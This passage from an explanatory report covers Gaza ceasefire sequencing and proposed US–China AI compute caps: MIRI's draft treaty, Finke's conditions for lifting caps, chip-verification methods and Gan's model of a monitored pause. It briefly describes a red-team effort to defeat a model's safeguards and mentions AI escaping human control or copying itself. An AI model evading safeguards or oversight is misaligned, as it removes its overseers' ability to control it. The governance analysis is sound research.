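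The two could still have been reconciled if Israel first returned to the yellow line, Hamas then disarmed, and Israel then withdrew further. But a week later Mladenov ruled out this sequence when he said that Israel would not have to leave even its current positions until Hamas had disarmed. He said the later withdrawal would happen "sector by sector", once the weapons were unusable.

Netanyahu rejected the roadmap, telling his cabinet on 9 August that the army would not carry out "any withdrawal until Hamas is genuinely disarmed" (Große, 2026, *Netanyahu rejects Trump-backed Gaza peace plan*). Reuters' *Explainer-Trump's Gaza plan hinges on Hamas disarmament, Israeli withdrawals* (2026) reports that the militants had endorsed the terms and Israel had rejected them. Israeli officials particularly disliked the plan to store surrendered weapons inside Gaza, where Hamas might recover them. Netanyahu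 also faced an election in October and coalition partners who opposed giving up any territory.

Each side has a reasonable fear. Israel could hand over land and find that Hamas had kept enough rifles and tunnels to repeat the attack of October 2023. Hamas could surrender its weapons and find that Israel stayed, since the resolution sets no date for Israel to give up its security perimeter and names nobody to decide when it should. Gaza health officials reported that Israeli attacks had killed more than 1,250 Palestinians between the ceasefire and early August, while Israel reported five soldiers killed. *Hollow Promises* (2026), a report by the conflict research organization International Crisis Group, urged governments to insist that disarmament and withdrawal proceed in lockstep, and to stop making aid depend on either.

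### The autumn of 2026

The roadmap then stalled before its first phase. Israel's cabinet had approved an initial deployment of the stabilization force in July but suspended the decision. An Israeli official cited in *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment* (Ravid, 2026) said the roadmap contradicted secret understandings between Israel and the United States. If these understandings exist, Hamas accepted the roadmap's sequence without knowing what the United States, its main guarantor, had promised Israel.

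In May the board had named Hamas as the principal obstacle, but by November it was also blaming Israel. Josh Gruenbaum, an adviser to the board, said that Israelis who wanted to know why disarmament had not begun "should ask their own government", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*. The stabilization force could not enter until Israel signed a legal agreement on the force's status. Two days later Mladenov warned Netanyahu in a letter that the board would hand back its mandate if Israel did not keep its ceasefire commitments, according to Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* The election of 27 October had been inconclusive, and Netanyahu's rival Gadi Eisenkot was trying to form a government.

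On 29 November Israel approved a limited deployment and signed the agreement. Ravid's sources expected the first troops to come from Morocco and Uganda. But under the roadmap, disarmament starts only after a two-week ceasefire. Israel still refused to accept that ceasefire and was carrying out strikes every day, mostly against Hamas members. Israel's foreign ministry called Hamas "the only obstacle to progress", while Hamas said it remained committed to the agreement and that Israel had to honour the ceasefire.

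Mladenov told the Security Council on 30 November that both sides had been slow and that neither could use the other's delay as an excuse, according to Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*. The stabilization force's logistics base was finished, and officials had chosen sites for collecting and destroying weapons. Donors had pledged $17 billion, but the board had called in only about $280 million because large-scale rebuilding had to wait for verified disarmament. He and other board members briefed Trump the same day. On 1 December Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, wrote that the president fully supported the plan and that both sides had to fulfil their commitments. Israel had not withdrawn and Hamas had not begun to disarm under the roadmap.

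### Insisting on prior disarmament, and relaxing the demand

Britain insisted that the IRA give up weapons before talks, but it got none in more than two years, and the IRA ended its ceasefire during that time. Dropping the demand brought the ceasefire back within weeks and made an agreement possible nine months later. But the IRA gave up no weapons for another three and a half years after the agreement. It began disarming only after unionists had let Sinn Féin into government and then repeatedly threatened to bring that government down. Relaxing the precondition therefore gave republicans something to lose, and the threat of losing it helped bring about the disarmament that the precondition had failed to achieve.

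In Gaza, Israel's insistence on complete disarmament before withdrawal had likewise produced no disarmament by the end of November 2026. The relaxed version got Hamas to agree, at least on paper, to give up its weapons, which it had avoided discussing seriously for months. Hamas may have agreed only because it expected Israel to pull back first. The board returned to the stricter order four days later, and Israel rejected even that document, so nobody has found out what Hamas would surrender in a real step-for-step exchange. The two-week ceasefire would be a way to start finding out without Israel giving up any territory, and Israel could resume its strikes if Hamas then refused to hand over its weapons.

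## Proposed AI compute agreements: when the limits would be lifted

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the compute developers may use to train an AI system. Developers measure this compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. AI systems have generally become more capable as training runs have grown. Compute is easier to measure before training than dangerous abilities, which nobody can reliably predict, although a cap on those abilities would address people's concerns more directly. Large training runs also need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can find and count.

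No such agreement exists. The proposals are drafts by researchers, and the United States and China have so far agreed on much less.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

In late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited the White House, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to their statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

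Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The next day Trump told reporters that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would start.

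None of this restricts what either country may develop, so there are no such restrictions to lift yet. Neither government has announced any way to verify or enforce compliance.

### A shared cap and a one-sided control

In most of the earlier cases, one side imposed a restriction and the other complied in order to end it. A compute cap would bind both the United States and China until they decided that further AI development was safe. Compliance alone would not lift it, so a country could observe the cap fully for ten years and still be bound by it if nobody had yet learned how to make more powerful systems safe.

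US export controls on AI chips are much closer to sanctions. They restrict China but not the United States, which could loosen them in return for verified limits on Chinese AI. In November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Four days later Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". He said he would also accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own.

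The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, has published a proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China that would deny AI chips to any country outside its agreement. A country that joined and accepted verified limits could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters. This offer is meant for countries other than China, which would be a founding member, so the proposal does not set out what China would have to do to end the American controls.

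A deal with China could work the same way, with the United States approving chip sales in portions while China let inspectors verify a limit on its training runs. The United States could not easily recover delivered chips, although they wear out and become obsolete. Rented computing power would be safer to offer first, because a data centre can cut off a customer immediately. The November rules made that kind of relief scarcer.

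Washington might not want this trade. Bessent described the American lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a verified limit on China would not remove that reason for keeping the controls. China could then comply and get nothing in return, as Iraq had reason to expect in the 1990s. Relief might also be worth less to China than it appears. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind.

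China also has restrictions of its own that it could lift in exchange for concessions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. China might therefore gain access to chips by offering minerals, without accepting any limit on AI.

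### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

The institute's main proposal is a shared cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. They fear that people would lose control of such a system, and that this could lead to human extinction. Their draft sets these limits:

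| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen H100s, which are widely used Nvidia chips, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident. The ban would affect companies much more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

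Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 243 times as much compute at the start. Even without a decision to raise it, the cap would therefore allow more capable models each year, unless governments also stopped the research or kept lowering the cap.

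The draft includes a possible route into the agreement, in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
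3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but the order makes sense because each side would have a baseline of the other's data centres before it gave up any training. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of stage 2. But the two governments have not announced that they will disclose their systems or training runs, and stage 4 would require far more of them than the earlier stages.

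### How that cap would end

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers in AI *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a record of solving problems over many years.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and proliferation.
- A globally monitored AI project exists and proceeds with caution.

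World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, and the details are open to debate. The draft's articles on duration and amendment do not include the conditions. Under those articles, the agreement has no end date, and any amendment needs a consensus of its Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Legally, the cap would end only if both governments agreed to end it.

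The draft allows some flexibility short of that. The head of its technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless a council member objected. In an emergency, the same official could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

A country could not resume training by leaving the agreement, because it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July and still acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist.

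### Finke's four tests

Finke (2026), a July workshop paper in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, deals only with the conditions for ending a cap. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a compute cap like the institute's, but that research continues, so AI keeps improving under the cap. He also assumes that some weaker countries stay outside the agreement and that the signatories cannot switch off each other's chips. The signatories' main reason to comply would be their reputation.

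Finke first looked for precedents in earlier agreements, including the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. They mainly address states that want to leave before then. The settlements imposed on Germany and Iraq did include conditions for lifting the restrictions, which suggests that states write such conditions more readily for others than for themselves.

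He then proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether it has been met, from evidence that all the signatories trust.
- **Sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

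Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments take the danger from AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. He grades the types of condition as follows:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
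| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties write the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and a few are debatable. In the text, he rates the precedent for having no condition "low", not "medium". He rates the incident test high on verifiability, but notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident. *Preparedness*, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only type that scores high on accuracy, but he admits that how to measure it is an open problem.

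His recommendation therefore postpones the choice. The cap would apply immediately and run for five years, during which a new organization would draft conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would then have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

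Finke models his proposed agreement on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, he reverses that order. His agreement would set the limits first and settle later how to lift them.

A state could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke based that period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

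### Who would certify that AI is safe

Safety would be much harder to certify than disarmament. In Iran, inspectors counted centrifuges and weighed uranium. A body that certified AI safety would have to use evidence from smaller systems to judge larger ones that the cap had prevented anyone from training. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, so success with smaller ones might not carry over.

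Finke considers appointing a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap, and to recommend ending the cap if it made little difference. But governments may disagree with the experts about how much risk is acceptable, or care more about unemployment than about losing control of AI. They would be reluctant to let a council overrule them on these questions.

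The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems. For instance, it might ask for mathematical proof that a system obeys safety rules, although many developers think that is unachievable. It might also ask for a full explanation of how a system produces its outputs, but researchers have not agreed on what would count as one.

A third option is to test whether people can make a system produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but in a later public challenge several people did so within five days. A government that had lifted a cap after the first result would soon have regretted it. As with inspections for hidden missiles, the value of a clean result depends on how hard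 people have looked and where.

Companies with a financial interest in ending the cap would also work on passing any published test, whether or not this made their systems safer. If governments required a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. A strict version of this requirement might never be met even without sabotage. The AI Risk Repository, a database that Finke cites, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors.

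Keeping the test cases secret and having several independent teams run them would help. But Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier AI research. Many of the best-qualified judges would probably have worked for the companies they were judging, or hope to work for them.

### What happens if the parties cannot agree

Under the institute's draft, either the United States or China could keep the cap in place indefinitely by refusing its consent. This resembles the "reverse veto" that kept sanctions on Iraq, except that a government that blocked relief for Iraq could still sell its own oil, while one that refused to lift the compute cap would remain bound by it. That makes a frivolous refusal less likely, but a country might still prefer to keep the cap if it was behind in AI and expected to lose a race, or if it was secretly breaking the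 cap.

The institute's earlier proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of the institute's leaders. Under that draft, a council of fifteen states would have settled most questions by majority vote, so no single country could have blocked a higher cap. But with a quorum of ten, as few as six votes could have changed the thresholds against the wishes of both the United States and China. It is hard to imagine either country accepting that, and the later version gives each a veto.

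In Finke's plan, by contrast, deadlock would end the cap after five years. A country that wanted to end it could reject every condition the new organization proposed and refuse an extension. Finke suggests that a subset of the signatories could approve the conditions. That would stop one country from blocking them, but a major power that lost the vote might withdraw.

A known end date also rewards countries and companies for preparing to race. They could spend the five years building data centres, collecting training data and improving their methods. Finke recognizes that developers who expected no renewal would do this, and that governments might have to tighten the limits to compensate. He also expects interested parties to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

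If training methods improved at the threefold yearly rate, a company that returned to its old scale of training after five years would get the equivalent of 243 times its old compute, even without new chips. The institute's research restrictions are meant to prevent such a jump, whereas Finke's plan accepts that research will continue. The limits in the Iran deal also had end dates, but the deal collapsed before the main nuclear limits expired, so it offers little guidance.

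Finke envisages raising the cap gradually once the conditions are met. This would be safer than ending the cap on one day, because governments could study slightly more powerful systems before allowing the next increase. If something went wrong, they could stop raising the cap, but they might not be able to reverse the effects of the last increase. For example, lowering the cap would not remove copies of a model that a developer had already released openly.

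### The case against any cap

Many people reject a compute cap altogether. Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China win. The leading country would lose the most from a shared cap, and Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up that lead and some of the benefits of better AI. The agreement would also require governments to monitor researchers and approve training code, and governments could abuse those powers.

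Another objection is that more capable AI may be necessary for safety. Defenders could use it to protect computer networks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on automating alignment research. If AI could solve the alignment problem fairly quickly, a long halt would delay the solution.

Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour attackers however good the defences are. They also doubt that it would be safe to rely on early systems able to do alignment research. They argue that power could be abused without an agreement too, since perhaps ten people or fewer could end up controlling superintelligence. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the alternatives, but they do not show that two rival governments could run a halt well for decades. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured a slower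 pace, but they too questioned whether an international agreement was feasible.

The objection is stronger because nobody has yet written a condition for lifting the cap that is both accurate and easy to verify. A cap meant to be temporary could therefore become permanent, or end on a date unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and would rather risk a halt that lasts too long, but someone who thinks the chance of extinction is tiny has little reason to risk such a halt.

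Finke mentions that governments could avoid the problem of lifting a cap by instead banning specific abilities, such as an AI system copying itself without human help or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The ban could stay in force indefinitely while other AI development continued. But governments would need a definition of each ability that developers could not get around, and Finke acknowledges that nobody has one yet.

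## Proposed AI compute agreements: verifying and enforcing each step

Before raising a compute cap, the United States and China would each want to know whether the other had kept to it. Nobody has yet had to check compliance with such a cap, so the methods come from research papers and a few laboratory tests. They fit a sequence of four stages:

| Stage | What an inspector could certify | Main methods | Readiness |
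|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and count chips | The declared chips exist and are where the owner reported them | Physical counts, cameras, factory and sales records | Usable now, if governments grant access |
| Gather them in monitored sites | No declared chip has left or been switched on without notice | Resident inspectors, cameras, cutting the power | Usable now, but intrusive |
| Verify their use | The chips ran only the work their owner declared | Sensors, network recordings, repeating samples of the work | Mostly at the research stage |
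| Raise the cap | New training runs stay within the new limit | The same methods, plus review of training code | Depends on the earlier stages |

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them into data centres. They would also install cameras to make sure nobody removed any chips. Alternatively, a chip's location could be estimated by having it answer signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. This would avoid the need for a visit, but the chip would have to hold a secret key that its owner could not extract, which probably requires better chip security.

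*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes simpler checks for export controls, such as a live video tour that an auditor directs or a short-notice request to return some chips. It suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement could adopt.

These checks establish whether a declaration is correct. To judge whether it is complete, inspectors would compare it with the number of chips that factories have made. The factories' records should be much better than Iraq's were, because few companies are involved. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

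Taiwan's status is an obstacle, since China claims the island and would be reluctant to sign a treaty with it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

Even with so few manufacturers, many chips are hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organization, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remainder, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had matched only 15% of the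 chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

Satellites can find large data centres. A site with about 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Below that size, sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

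### If one chip in a hundred is missing

Suppose a country declares 10 million top-end chips and inspectors cannot find 1% of them. The following is plain arithmetic, not an estimate from any of the papers. It takes each chip to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the rating of an H100, and assumes that training uses 40% of that capacity:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

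10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The missing chips could therefore complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. They would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft after about seven hours. Even 10,000 chips would pass it in three days. A real secret project would be slower, because it would need fast connections between the chips, a large power supply and skilled staff.

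The discrepancy in the chip count might also have an innocent explanation. Chips break, owners scrap or resell them, and clerks count some twice. Inspectors had the same difficulty telling innocent discrepancies from concealment in Iraq's weapons accounts.

One good reason to settle the chip count before first raising the cap is that hidden chips become more dangerous afterwards. Developers who train larger models legally will produce better models and methods, and anyone with a secret data centre can try to copy them.

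Raising the cap would also weaken one test for cheating. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), the first author of the institute's draft, suggests testing models for improvements that the declared work cannot explain. Such an improvement would be suspicious while the cap is fixed, but once the cap rises, everyone's models improve and a cheat's progress is much harder to pick out. The evidence would also deteriorate in the meantime, as it did in North Korea's spent fuel, because owners sell chips and employees who remember where the chips went leave.

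A government that insisted on finding every chip could keep the cap in place indefinitely, much as the demand that Iraq account for all its weapons kept its oil off the market. The agreement could instead tolerate a small number of missing chips. If the parties wanted a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take at least a year, they could accept up to about 8,000 missing chips, or 0.08% of the 10 million. Satellites can't reliably detect a data center that small, so the parties would rely mostly on factory records and informants to judge whether more were missing.

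### Gathering the chips and checking their use

The institute's draft would require any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s to be in a monitored site. Inspectors would then have far fewer places to watch, and an operator could cut the power to a whole site from one point. But a rival would learn exactly where the owner's computing power was, although the larger data centres are hard to hide anyway. The same trade-off between transparency and security made Iraq obstruct inspections.

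Each site could keep a register of the work its chips had done, a method called *compute accounting*. Inspectors would confirm the entries, for example by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both governments trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a prohibited run.

Inspectors have little margin for error at a large site. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. At the speeds assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 chip-hours. Even if inspectors confirmed how 99% of the site's chip-hours were used, the remaining 1% would be just enough for a run at the limit.

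*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of evidence that could fill such gaps. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually verify compliance largely by itself, so the others could still work if one failed. Governments could use the three human sources soonest. Until researchers make substantial progress on the technical ones, a determined state could probably get around them.

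*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence without a device on every chip. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A slow connection can carry a chatbot's answers to its users, but not the much larger flow of data that the groups need to train a model together. Limiting connection speeds this way would probably require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code.

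Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reported a test of the sensor approach, in which a probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Software learned to recognize permitted work without being given any examples of training. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training and caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

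This is impressive for one chip running a small model, but the method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the operator tampers with that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training. Inspectors therefore need a reliable baseline for each chip's behaviour as well as a reliable count of the chips.

False alarms are another difficulty. The monitor raised one during 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could presumably adjust the settings or look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who studied it and adapted.

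### Why lowering the cap again restores little

Governments can restore most sanctions, as the snapback on Iran showed, and the target starts losing trade again. Lowering a compute cap would prevent the next large training run, but models trained under the higher cap would still exist. Anyone with access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, can copy them.

Developers also learn methods while training models, and they cannot withdraw a method once they have published it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. If developers published a similar advance while the cap was higher, then even after the cap returned to 10²⁴ FLOP, they could train models as capable as those that previously took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

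Governments could recover some control if new models stayed inside monitored sites, where inspectors could order the operators to stop running them. Scher and Thiergart consider using strong security to keep model weights from leaving a data centre. Scher doubts that companies could protect their models from a well-resourced state, and notes that a new training method may be a small piece of knowledge that is hard to keep secret.

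One way to limit the damage is to keep most chips switched off and grant relief by allowing them to be switched on. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as the most reliable fallback when inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, provided someone continuously checks that the chips stay off. A government could approve a tenth of the chips, watch what happened and withhold approval for the rest.

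Like the plants at Yongbyon, though, idle chips stay with their owner, who can restart them. According to Scher and colleagues, destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

Shared control could make a restart harder. Under some proposals, chips would stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. If both governments had to sign each licence, neither could openly restart its chips alone. But if the chips stopped whenever the governments disagreed, each could shut down the other's data centres, including those that run hospitals and banks. If the chips kept running instead, a government that was cheating could refuse to have them switched off. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement through such devices, to guard against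 abuse. That favours leaving the chips on, which would weaken the control when one side needed it. The country that holds the chips might also find a way around the licence, so inspectors would still have to be on site to detect this.

The governments could also raise the cap in small steps and pause after each one, as Finke suggests. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP takes seven doublings, or about three years at six-month intervals. During each pause, inspectors would check compliance and researchers would test the new models. The institute's draft would let its technical body examine a model during training and stop the run if the model behaved worryingly.

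A dangerous ability could still appear between two steps, and the steps may be larger than they seem. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, six months of research is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much compute, so each doubling of the cap acts more like a 3.5-fold increase.

### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that long pauses have a drawback of their own. Gan models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to stop improving their AI while they continue safety research. Either might secretly improve its AI, and each needs enough time to respond if the other does.

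The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, which both pay for, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, each then decides whether to pause or to cheat. Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average monthly rate that rises with spending. If a finding arrives in time, the honest country restarts its own programme and they race after all. Otherwise the cheat wins a lasting advantage. In Gan's example, the outcomes have these values for each country before the cost of monitoring:

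| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country gets a payoff of 2.5 from pausing. Cheating gets it 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time. A 32% chance of timely discovery is therefore enough to make cheating no better than pausing. To reach that chance, the monthly rate of findings multiplied by the number of months available must be at least 0.383.

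A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings. The highest rate they will accept is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, they need at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months, to catch a cheat.

At the start of the pause they have longer than that, because the follower would take 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins later therefore has more computing power to match the same halted AI. It would take 8.6 months to catch up if it began one year into the pause and 5.7 months if it began after two. After month 18.9, the time available is less than 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is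 worth to them.

By comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan does not conclude that a five-year pause is impossible, and he stresses that the figure of 18.9 months depends on inputs he chose. Changing one at a time moves it a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
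|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The honest country takes a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Gan says some of the values behind the outcomes are not based on evidence. He also assumes that findings are always correct, whereas real inspectors would face false alarms and missing paperwork. In the main example, the leader's own chance to cheat stays fixed at 12 months. If it shrinks as computing power grows, the pause may hold only until month 12.4.

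The most debatable assumption is that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. The 18.9-month limit therefore applies only if even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

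His general point is easier to accept than the date. As long as countries keep adding chips, a secret programme can move faster each year, so an inspection schedule that was fast enough at the start may later be too slow. If cheating began in month 12 and inspectors took ten months to find it, they would be too late. A limit on chip production, which some of the proposals include, would address the cause directly. In his example, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

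### Research that needs few chips

The research restrictions in the institute's draft would be much harder to verify than the chip limits. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft leaves groups of chips equivalent to up to sixteen H100s unmonitored.

Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale. Scher therefore sees particular value in reviewing the code for all training on monitored clusters. A secret group could invent a method on hidden chips, but using that method to train a model on the big declared clusters would risk exposing it. The review could not detect a group that did all its training on hidden chips.

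One proposal lists 28 possible measures. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and signed statements from employees would be fairly simple to introduce. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a right to short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, but none has used it. Permanent auditors could work inside declared AI companies, alongside software that checks code for banned research.

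Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Few people have the necessary skills, which makes a ban easier to enforce. But AI systems are taking over more of the work. If they can eventually do all of it, a secret project will need only chips and a copied model, and it will have fewer employees who could report it.

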